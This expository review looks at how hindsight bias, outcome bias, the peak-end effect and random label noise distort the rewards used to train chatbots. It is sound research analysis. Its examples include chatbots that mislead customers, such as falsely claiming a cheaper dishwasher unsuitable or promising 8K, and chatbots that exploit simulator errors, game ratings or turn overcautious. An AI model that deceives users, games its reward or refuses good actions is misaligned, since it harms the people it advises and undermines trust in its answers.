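People who bought nothing got no new information before their second rating. Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that none of the TVs has 8K when one of them does. The customer leaves with a utility of 0 instead of up to 1, and never learns that the chatbot was wrong. Hindsight ratings of this kind lower the reward for bad purchases but not for missed good ones, so training on them could make a chatbot too ready to talk people out of buying.

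Liang and colleagues report a related failure. A simulated customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had such racks, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot claimed that only the $950 model was suitable. The customer bought it and, seeing only that it met the requirement, had no reason to complain. True utility was 770/950, or 0.81, when it could have been 1. The researchers also tested a fuller version, called oracle hindsight, in which the judge gets the complete information. Real customers seldom have that information, because few go back to read the specifications of the dishwashers they didn't buy.

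The simulator can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues tested this by using the small chatbot model as its own world model. True utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, although the small model simulated results less accurately. But it is much easier to simulate whether a product meets a requirement, given the product table, than to simulate the effects of changing careers.

Hiding the conversation from the simulator removes the chatbot's incentive to persuade it, but the chatbot can still exploit the simulator's mistakes. If a world model overrates one brand of television, recommending that brand will get more reward than it should. The chatbot can learn this by trying several brands and comparing the rewards, without influencing the simulator. In this respect, an inaccurate simulator is like the faulty reward models that Gao and colleagues studied.

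It is also unclear how well language models stand in for human judges. Liang and colleagues had 30 people evaluate each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the language model in all ten. This is encouraging, but with so few scenarios, a model that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still match it in all ten about once in 18 attempts. Reporting only the majority also hides how much individuals disagree, which matters more for restaurants than for 8K resolution.

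The researchers could calculate true utility in the shop, so they could have trained on it directly, without a judge. Judges are needed for outcomes like a holiday, which a simulator might describe but can't determine the value of for a particular person. Nobody in these experiments had to make that kind of judgement.

### Approval and regret among Claude's users

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. A program summarised the conversations so that the researchers did not see them. The study looked for what it calls disempowerment potential, which is the risk that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, that Claude was making moral judgements for them, or that it was making their personal decisions or writing their personal messages. Severe cases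 were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

The researchers classified over 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, interactions where the risk was moderate or severe had an above-average share of thumbs-up. This held across subjects, so it doesn't happen merely because people who discuss relationships give more generous ratings than people who want help with code.

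The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened, and found that ratings differed by the type of harm. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These interactions had far fewer thumbs-up than average. Other users had adopted false beliefs, including elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most still held these beliefs, and interactions of this type had more thumbs-up than average.

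Both groups had seen consequences of what Claude told them. The users who sent the messages recognised that the result was bad and traced it to the advice. But someone who breaks with a friend over an imagined plot may see the break as a lucky escape. That person's late rating would be as mistaken as an early one, and they would probably be more confident in it.

The low ratings in the first group need some caution, because the program often flagged those conversations for their remarks of regret. People who regret a message but never tell Claude don't appear in the group. The users who press the buttons are also a self-selected minority. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer, so the data can't show that the risky content itself attracted the approval. An experiment published in *Science* gives some support for that explanation. Stanford (2026) reports that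 people who received agreeable advice about personal conflicts became surer that they were right and less empathetic, and still preferred the agreeable chatbot.

A trained reward model doesn't always reflect this sort of approval. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had a reward model choose the best. They had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The answers it chose were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so it neither strongly favoured such answers, as raw thumbs-up ratings might have suggested, nor filtered them out. They recommend training on how users fare in the long term instead of on momentary satisfaction.

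### Advisers who are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps people to find out that they were misled, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. On the first four, one chatbot always argued for the right answer and another always for the wrong one. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others didn't. On the fifth question, the chatbot always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it changed the participant's mind.

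| Participant's position on the fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Adviser previously always right | Adviser previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser whose advice had always failed was about as persuasive as one whose advice had always succeeded. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The unsure participants with and without feedback were in separate experiments, but the researchers randomly assigned the confident participants to feedback or no feedback, and the pattern was the same.

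The participants also rated afterwards, on a seven-point scale, how likely they would be to follow the adviser's advice in real life. These ratings are more relevant to the question of rewards. Participants who knew the answers gave the good adviser 4.1 and the bad one 2.5. Those who didn't know gave them 4.5 and 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance. If these ratings were used as a reward, knowing the answers would more than double the difference in reward between the good and bad advisers.

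People trusted the adviser from the first conversation and lost trust only when they learned of errors. Their trust didn't grow as a good adviser proved reliable. In one of the experiments without feedback, participants accepted the chatbot's answer in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, so they did recognise some of the false arguments. But they were just as ready to believe the same adviser later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need outside confirmation before they blame the adviser.

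Even people who received feedback couldn't tell whether the bad adviser was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them. This matters less for a reward signal than for the person being advised, because a low rating discourages both mistakes and deception.

The feedback in these experiments was immediate, correct and beyond dispute. Jones and colleagues point out that people who take advice on money, diet or careers may have to wait a long time for a result. A failed job application has many possible causes besides the advice. In personal and political disputes, people may never get an answer. Simulated hindsight could supply some of the missing feedback, but it would need something like the researchers' answer key, and feedback is most lacking where nobody has one. The participants were also mostly students with no money at stake, and people might look harder for errors when their savings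 depend on it.

### Two weeks after the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 2,302 people, representative of the British population, talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their own health, careers or relationships. Later, 75% reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the follow-up came two weeks later, and the figure was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes advice.

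The long-term well-being of people who followed the advice was not significantly different from that of people who had only had a casual conversation. A developer who counted following the advice as a success would have recorded a success in three cases out of four.

People use some judgement before they act. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study that followed users of personalised models over time, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. But people can see the quality of the reasons before the outcome, and a chatbot can learn to imitate good reasons. Jones and colleagues' bad adviser gave fluent reasons for its wrong answers.

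The result on well-being has several possible explanations. The advice may have been useless, or good for some people and bad for others. A single 20-minute conversation may be too short to affect something as broad as well-being, and career advice could take years to help. The trial gives no reason to think the advice did lasting harm on average.

A control group makes it possible to measure whether advice helped. Someone who feels fine two weeks after taking a chatbot's advice can't know whether they would have felt fine anyway, and may give the chatbot five stars for it. Waiting longer doesn't help, because they never see what would have happened if they had ignored the advice. A developer could instead assign users at random to different versions of a chatbot and later ask everyone how they are doing, without mentioning the chatbot. The difference between the averages would include harm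 that people feel but don't connect with the advice. However, an average for each version wouldn't show which conversations had gone wrong.

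## How does knowing the outcome distort a judgement?

A customer who waits for the delivery before rating a shop's chatbot knows whether its claims were true, but that knowledge can also distort the rating. Suppose the chatbot recommended a reliable brand and the customer got one of its few faulty products. The customer may decide that anyone could have seen this coming (hindsight bias) or that the recommendation was a bad one (outcome bias). Outcome bias can occur without hindsight bias, since people who agree on the odds may still rate a decision lower because it turned out badly. The *peak-end effect* also distorts judgements of experiences that last for some time, because people's overall memory of an experience depends mostly on its most intense moment and its end, and hardly at all on how long it lasted.

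### Hindsight bias

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war that the British began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Four other groups made the same estimates after reading that one of the outcomes had occurred. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so three of them read a false one. All five groups were supposed to base their estimates on the description alone.

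Reading that an outcome had occurred raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one run, students who weren't told the result put the probability of a British victory at 34%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. The reported outcome also affected which details students considered relevant. Students who thought the British had won found the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" more relevant than did students who thought they had lost. Knowing the outcome could similarly distort a customer's judgement when they look back over twenty messages for the one that led to a bad purchase.

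In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They overestimated how much they would have known.

Some change of mind after an outcome is reasonable. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four indistinguishable wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas. If the Gurkhas then win a fifth, the judge can reasonably put their chance of winning such a war above 50%. Similarly, a faulty television is some evidence against its brand if nobody knew how reliable the brand was. Only change beyond what the evidence supports is bias, and its size is hard to determine for a one-off event.

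A 2004 meta-analysis by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies and found a modest average effect of about 0.39 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. One with 890 participants succeeded in 2021, with an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but the other two, in 2024 and 2025, failed. The effect is probably real, but a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

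### Outcome bias

In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students, along with how each had turned out. The students knew everything the decision-maker had known, but they still rated the thinking as better, and the decision-maker as more competent, when the result was good. The students who were asked whether results should count said they shouldn't.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, repeated one of these cases. A 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but some patients die from the operation itself. His doctor went ahead. People rated the decision on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores meant it was correct. The average was 1.66 if the operation succeeded and 0.88 if the patient died. The stated risk of death appears to have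 been 8% in the version where he lived and 2% in the version where he died. If so, people gave the safer decision the lower score. Both averages were still positive, so people didn't judge the doctor by the result alone.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites similar findings about gambling, business decisions and football. Real incentives don't remove the effect. In an experiment that Andy Brownback and Michael Kuhn published in 2019, participants judged the effort of a worker whose results depended partly on luck. Luck affected their judgements even though they could see the effort exactly. Judges with no stake were just as biased, and participants who could have avoided the information about luck didn't.

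Romain Gauriot and Lionel Page found the same effect outside the laboratory by comparing footballers whose shots hit the goalpost. Whether such a shot goes in is nearly random, yet evaluators rated the scorers more highly and managers favoured them in later decisions.

### The peak-end effect

In a 1996 study by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman, patients rated their pain every minute during a medical procedure, which for 154 of them was a colonoscopy, and afterwards judged the total amount of pain. These later judgements correlated with their pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes. The colonoscopies lasted from a few minutes to about an hour, but patients didn't remember the longer ones as noticeably worse.

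In a later trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes for a randomly chosen half. The extra time was uncomfortable but not very painful. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant, rating it 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others.

A learner rewarded with such memories could discover the same trick. Suppose a patient's rating is the average of the worst pain and the final pain. A procedure that ends at its worst moment, with a pain of 8, gets an 8. Adding ten minutes at a pain of 2 lowers the rating to 5, although the patient suffers more in total. Similarly, a shop's chatbot might waste an hour of a customer's time and still earn a good rating by ending with a voucher. This may not all be error, since a patient who remembers less pain may be more willing to come back for the next check-up. But a developer who wants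 to reduce total pain shouldn't use these ratings as the reward.

### Which errors mislead a learner?

Luck alone does no lasting harm if the ratings equal true utility. The table compares three actions. A gives +1 in 90% of cases and −5 in the other 10%. B always gives 0.2. D gives +1 in 95% of cases and −40 in the other 5%.

| Action | True average | Average if judges double every loss | Average on a scale that stops at −1 |
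|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | −1.05 | −3.05 | 0.9 |

With accurate ratings, A's average settles at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, and the learner correctly prefers A to B. Any single rating may still be a poor guide to the decision. If ratings are meant to judge the decision, someone who rates A −5 after a bad outcome and +1 after a good one shows a lot of outcome bias. But the learner still gets the right answer, because the ratings are in proportion to what happened.

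If judges score the bad result as −10 instead of −5 because it "should have been foreseen", A's average falls to 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, which is below B's 0.2. The learner then switches to B and becomes overcautious. It switches as soon as judges score the loss below −7, an exaggeration of only 40%.

Exaggerated praise has the opposite effect, and a small exaggeration is enough if the action usually works. If judges add half a point to every good result of A and subtract half a point from every bad one, A's average score rises by 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4. This makes A look twice as good as it is, even though the bias is equal in both directions.

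Unbiased judges can also understate a disaster if the rating scale doesn't go low enough. D's true average is 0.95 − 2 = −1.05, but if the lowest possible rating is −1, its average rating is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so D looks better than both A and B. Star ratings have this fault, because a customer who gives one star to a television with the wrong resolution can't give a lower rating to one that causes a house fire.

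Pairwise comparisons don't solve this. When a person compares one result of D with one result of B, they prefer D's result 95% of the time. If the reward model's only input is the action the system took, the Bradley-Terry formula puts D ahead by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, and would do so even if the disaster were −4,000.

A reward model that is given the results can score +1 and −40 separately. In principle, it could estimate how bad −40 is from how rarely people prefer it by mistake. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person would choose −5 over 0.2 about once in 180 comparisons, and −10 over 0.2 about once in 27,000. No realistic set of comparisons would be large enough to show how much worse −40 is than −10.

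### Judging the result or judging the decision

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) presents the same difficulty as a theorem. In its example, a safe action is worth 0 and a gamble either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking only if the win is more than 10. A judge who compares single results without error will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the win is 9 or 11. The learner therefore can't work out whether to gamble, even from infinitely many such comparisons.

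Knox and colleagues therefore distinguish two models of what people do when they compare stretches of behaviour. In the usual model, people compare *returns*, the sums of the rewards received, which serve as the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. In the alternative they compare *regret*, which here means a calculated shortfall and not a feeling:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(regret₂ − regret₁), where regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

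V\*(s) is the best average total that the system could get from situation s. Q\*(s, a) is the average total if it first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The regret of an action is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a). When the choice is between A and B, V\* is 0.4, so A has a regret of 0 and B has a regret of 0.2, even on a day when A gives −5. When the choice is between D and B, D has a regret of 0.2 + 1.05 = 1.25, even if it happens to give +1. Someone who judged by regret would prefer B to D 78% of the time.

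To test which model describes people better, the researchers taught participants recruited online a delivery game on a grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a little with each move. The participants then compared pairs of short drives. The final data contained 1,812 choices by 50 people. The regret model had an average penalty of 0.57, against 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for guessing. These penalties mean that the models gave people's actual choices a typical probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively.

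This advantage is real but small. Nothing in the game happened by chance, so regret differs from return only in counting where the van starts and ends up. The data therefore show that people look ahead and prefer a van that is getting closer to its destination, but not whether they forgive a good decision with an unlucky result. The bypass case suggests that people don't entirely forgive one. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the question is put.

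Judging decisions also requires knowledge that the judge may lack. The regret model assumes that people recognise the better decision when they see it, but the television customer, for example, doesn't know how often each brand fails.

A training program can also go wrong if it treats approval of a promising move as the goal. To put numbers on an example from Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025), suppose that reaching a goal has a reward of 20 and the step before it has a reward of -1. After reaching the goal, the system must wait about 100 steps before it can try again, so going for the goal averages about 0.19 per step. If judges give the step before the goal +1 because it looks promising, a system that stays there scores 1 per step while really losing 1 per step. Going for the goal would score only about 0.21 per step. Van Roy blames this kind of confusion for a result in the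 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a policy trained on human comparisons climbed a ladder towards a key and stopped at the top.

A score based on regret shouldn't reward a program for waiting around, because every good decision scores 0 and every worse one scores below 0. But when scores are fitted to comparisons between equally long stretches of behaviour, they can all shift upwards by the same amount without changing any prediction. If they end up above zero, the program gains by waiting. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret and the program reads their answers as returns, and concludes that the mistake does little harm if developers avoid problems like this one.

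### Correcting the judges

Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that the simplest remedy, telling judges to disregard the outcome, is not enough. Language models have similar trouble. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked two models for yes-or-no decisions about people, with and without the person's race and gender. GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blind ones by 3.85 on average, measured in log-odds. When the researchers told it to ignore race and gender, the gap grew to 4.64. When they asked what it would have said if it hadn't known, the gap was 9.24. They succeeded when they let the model consult a fresh copy of itself that had never seen the information. They tested this method on race, gender and users' opinions, not on outcomes, but it would carry over easily.

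A human judge can't consult a fresh copy of themselves, but a developer can use a second judge who never learns the result. Deciding what else to hide is difficult, because a judge who sees only the shop conversation can't tell that the promise of 8K was false. The second judge should see everything the chatbot could see when it gave the advice, including the product table, but not whether the customer's set was later found to be faulty.

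A language model's training data may include the outcome. A developer who asks a model to judge an investment decision from September 2008 can't remove what it learned about the financial crisis. Liu, Wei and colleagues found in *ExAnte* that models often use later knowledge even when told to reason as of an earlier date. *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit of 15 models, cites evidence that the advantage from later knowledge persists after researchers remove company names. The problem doesn't arise with one customer's television delivery, which isn't in any model's training data.

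Another option is to write down forecasts before acting. If a judge agreed beforehand that A had a 10% chance of giving −5, it's harder for them to claim afterwards that the bad result was obvious. Judges can also use the records to see when blame is deserved, for instance if results forecast at 10% happen 30% of the time. But nobody can list every possible failure in advance, and forecasts take up the judges' time.

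The system can make the forecasts itself. In *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model predicts whether each of its attempts will succeed before an automatic checker or another model scores it. If the prediction was wrong, the attempt counts double in training. On science questions, the share of expected successes that turned out to be failures fell to 24% by the end of training, compared with 34% under the ordinary method and 33% when randomly chosen attempts counted double. On a second task, using software tools, the share was 34% with this method, 41% with the ordinary one and 36% with random doubling. Random doubling did about as well on accuracy, so the main benefit was that the model became better at judging its own work.

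This method doesn't separate bad luck from bad judgement. A system that takes action A will predict success, and one time in ten it will get an unexpected −5. If that −5 counts double, A's average is again −0.1 and the system again learns to choose B. The risk is small for science questions with fixed answers, but larger for outcomes that depend on chance.

### Asking about the decision and the result separately

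A shop could ask customers how the purchase turned out and, separately, whether the chatbot's advice was sound given the information it had. Wording alone won't stop the result from affecting the second answer. The bypass question asked only about the doctor's decision, and the result still affected people's answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports more success with training people to judge in a particular way, changing the question, or showing them the calculated return or regret of each option. Calculating return or regret requires a reward function, which the developer usually doesn't have yet.

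Using different judges for the two questions is more promising, and each kind of judge catches errors that the other misses. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in records of a simulated support desk, such as a refund of the correct amount without the required eligibility check. When a fault left the reply unchanged, a language model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of cases, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching records without faults equally often, so it hadn't detected anything. Given the full record and told to check each step, the same model caught all 200 of these faults and raised no false alarms in 100 clean records. However, it usually missed promises that the agent had invented in the final reply.

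### Inferring the bias from data

Developers could undo the distortion in a judge's ratings if they knew what it was, but ordinary data may not contain this information. A judge who counts a loss of 5 as 10 gives the same ratings as an accurate judge who lost 10. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a result of this kind for people who choose repeatedly between options. Suppose an option works 80% of the time, and a person notices every success but mistakes half the failures for successes. The option then appears to work 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 90% of the time. However long anyone watches, the person's choices will be exactly like those of an unbiased person whose option works 90% of the time.

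Biechy and colleagues show that intervention can help detect a bias that depends on what the person already believes, such as confirmation bias. If the observer makes an option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person stops choosing it, while a sufficiently biased person continues. The same test can fail to detect a fixed bias like the one in the example, and deliberately making options fail would be a strange way to treat customers.

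Fischhoff's design is a gentler way to address hindsight and outcome bias. A developer can show the same advice to several groups of raters, give each group a different hypothetical result, and ask them all to rate the advice's quality. If they all know the true odds, any difference between the groups is bias. In the bypass survey the difference was 0.78 points. A correction based on this difference should work on average for similar cases, but it won't fix individual ratings. The size of the bias may also differ between advice about a heart operation and advice about a television.

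### Language models that learn from luck

Replacing people with language models doesn't remove these biases. *Exploring the psychology of GPT-4's Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) began a series of tests that repeated psychology experiments on language models. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that the models showed much larger hindsight effects than people when judging legal responsibility. Those models are now several generations old.

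Nakayashiki tested 11 models from 2026 on a related weakness. Many AI agents write themselves lessons after each task and read them before the next. In the experiment, an agent could choose between two tools with long records. One had worked in 80% to 93% of runs and the other in 50% to 70%. The agent had used the better tool, which failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this failure, and a new session of the same model read the lesson and the full record, then chose a tool.

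The models chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading that lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. The effect was much smaller when the record included a statement that failures were independent of each other. Without that statement, a recent failure might mean that the tool has broken, so avoiding it isn't clearly a mistake. A lucky success by the worse tool had almost no corresponding effect, so the models were overcautious, like judges who count −5 as −10.

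Six of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, showed the effect clearly, while it was small or absent in the five Claude and GPT models. Adding three sentences to the instructions for writing lessons, which asked whether the decision had been sound given what the agent knew at the time, lowered the overall rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. A different instruction, which used the same wording after successes and failures and allowed the model to say that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%.

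## How much random error can the reward carry?

Unlike hindsight bias and outcome bias, random error averages out, and it's easy to calculate how many extra ratings that takes. But some of what looks like random error in a set of ratings is real disagreement, such as when two customers want different things. An example of actual random error is one customer giving different answers on Monday and Thursday for no reason.

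### Disagreement between people

*GDPval* (2025) tests AI models on tasks from real occupations. Experts in each occupation compared finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and two experts agreed 71% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts who compared 5,651 pairs of research reports agreed 71.4% of the time, and they agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. On some questions, people agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. They agreed 57.6% of the time about which reply was better in an emotional conversation in *AttuneBench* (2026), and 56% of the time about which argument was more persuasive in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026).

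People agree much more on narrower questions. In *MKA* (2026), people marked professional work against specific pass-or-fail criteria and gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. A shop could expect similar agreement if it asked whether the television had 8K resolution, and much less if it asked whether the chatbot's advice was good.

If every pair has one right answer and each person independently picks the wrong one with probability e (the *flip rate*), two people agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 71% then corresponds to a flip rate of about 18%, and 57.6% to about 30%.

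This calculation assumes that there is a right answer. Suppose 60% of customers like short replies, 40% like long ones, and nobody makes a mistake. Two random customers will agree only 52% of the time, and collecting more ratings will only give a more precise estimate of the 60–40 split. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers have to choose, among other things, whether to preserve disagreement or average it out, and they make these choices in very different ways, often without stating their reasons.

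### The same person, asked again

Asking the same person twice helps separate the two explanations. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten of them came back three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. Agreement was 74% when the first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. The other 24 cases were not all reversals, because "about the same" also counted as a change.

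If these people had settled preferences and made independent errors on the two days, 68% agreement between the days corresponds to a flip rate of 20%. That is about as much inconsistency as the *GDPval* experts showed with each other. But results from ten people doing a different task can't establish that experts disagree mainly because of random error.

People seem more consistent when they describe outputs than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again after a long delay. They gave the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and the average change was at most a third of a point.

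Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated an identical exchange with a chatbot more than once. They examined 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 25 cases, the researchers judged that the content gave no basis for a preference. One person, for example, gave the same one-line greeting 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In another 14, the person could reasonably have seen the answer in two ways. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced or evasive, and one person gave it 87 and later 54. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the proportions don't show how common such ratings are. Still, the cases illustrate a limit of averaging. The greeting's mean score is 53, and a thousand more ratings might make that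 average more precise without revealing anything about what the person values.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found asymmetric inconsistency in a second dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The less consistent half of the raters rated harm about 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be arithmetic, since someone who rates everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

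Some people may be better at judging than others. Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people check a chatbot's answers to reasoning questions twice. Good reasoners repeated 92% of their verdicts and poor reasoners 45%, while flipping a coin between "right" and "wrong" would have repeated about 50%. The study had only ten participants, so this is weak evidence.

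### Unnoticed swaps, careless clicks and sabotage

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether developers could catch slips by asking people to confirm or explain their choices. It used a psychology trick called *choice blindness*. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some comparisons, a new page showed the response they had chosen and asked for their reasons. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response as if they had chosen it.

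People objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. In 21% of cases they justified their "choice" with details from the response they had rejected. In about 35%, their reasons matched the response they had actually chosen, so some may have remembered it and either missed the swap or not bothered to complain. The experiment shows that a written justification is poor evidence that a label is correct, but it doesn't show that the original choices were random.

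Careless raters are easier to model. Someone who clicks at random has a flip rate of 50%, so if 15% of ratings come from such people and the rest are perfect, the overall flip rate is 7.5%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a rough idea of how common careless ratings are. It discarded 151 of 972 judgements (16%) because they were incomplete, came with a failed attention check or otherwise looked abnormal.

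A saboteur who always picks the worse answer has a flip rate of 100% and does twice as much damage per rating as a careless person. Real saboteurs would probably do more damage, because they don't have to spread their false ratings evenly. For example, a competitor of a television brand would give false ratings only in conversations about that brand, so the errors wouldn't be random.

### What random flips cost

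Let p be the share of people who would prefer answer A to answer B if nobody slipped, and let every choice flip with probability e. By a formula in Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, the share that the learner sees is

p′ = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Subtracting ½ from both sides and rearranging gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

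If a random fraction e of the judgements is flipped, A's lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e. At a flip rate of 0.3, a true preference of 55% for A looks like 52%.

The standard error of a share of n votes shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the learner needs 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many labels to detect a margin 0.4 times as large equally clearly. In this example, A's lead is two standard errors above zero after about 400 clean labels or about 2,500 noisy ones.

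| Flip rate e | Margin that remains | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 40% | 6.25 times |
| 0.4 | 20% | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 10% | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 0% | No number is enough |

The multipliers apply to close calls. For an 80% preference, a flip rate of 0.3 raises the number of labels needed about ninefold, but only from 7 to 65. By this reckoning, the *GDPval* experts' disagreements, if they were all random, would multiply the number of labels needed by about 2.4, which a developer could often afford.

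Reward models seem to behave roughly as the formula predicts. Wu trained two of them on about 160,000 comparisons, with a random share of the labels flipped. By the formula, a flip rate of 25% should halve the margin. Wu measured a related quantity, the average gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred and the rejected response. This gap halved at a flip rate of about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

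This loss barely affected the usual measure of a reward model, which is how often it scores the preferred response higher, however small the margin. For the smaller model, flipping 10% of the labels lowered this accuracy by only 0.9 points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5. When half the labels were flipped, they contained no information, and the model tended to score longer responses higher.

### Random errors during reinforcement learning

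A similar factor applies when the reward is a yes or a no. If a checker accepts a share FP of wrong answers and rejects a share FN of right ones, the learning signal shrinks by

J = 1 − FP − FN

which equals 1 − 2e when both rates are e. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses what follows. In the summary by Gupta and Joshi, the theory predicts slower learning when J is positive, aimless drift when it is zero and collapse when it is negative.

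Some models can learn despite a lot of random error in the reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a test, compared with 76% under correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. The theory evidently leaves out something about the model being trained.

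The grouping of errors also matters. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports on training with code, where the model makes several attempts at each problem and learns by comparing them. Reversing every verdict in up to 15% of the groups of attempts kept the best score within two points of normal, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by three to five points. One likely reason is that when every attempt in a group fails, reversing all the verdicts still leaves the model nothing to compare, whereas reversing just one rewards a failed attempt. The experiment drew new errors each time the model met a problem, so it didn't test the effect of persistent errors.

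Egashira and colleagues did test persistent errors. In one run, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so nearly all correct answers failed at first. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual. In another pair of runs, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one. Progress stalled when it accepted answers both above and below the right one. When it accepted them on only one side, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start but the results were worse, probably because the model learned to over- or underestimate.

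### When errors depend on the content

The flip formula assumes the same e for every comparison. Suppose customers who know the specifications would prefer the honest answer to a false promise of 8K in 80% of cases. Suppose also that most customers can't check the specifications, so the flip rate on this kind of comparison is 70%. The share who choose the honest answer is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%. A reward learned from these labels would favour the false promise, and more labels would only increase the statistical confidence in that wrong result.

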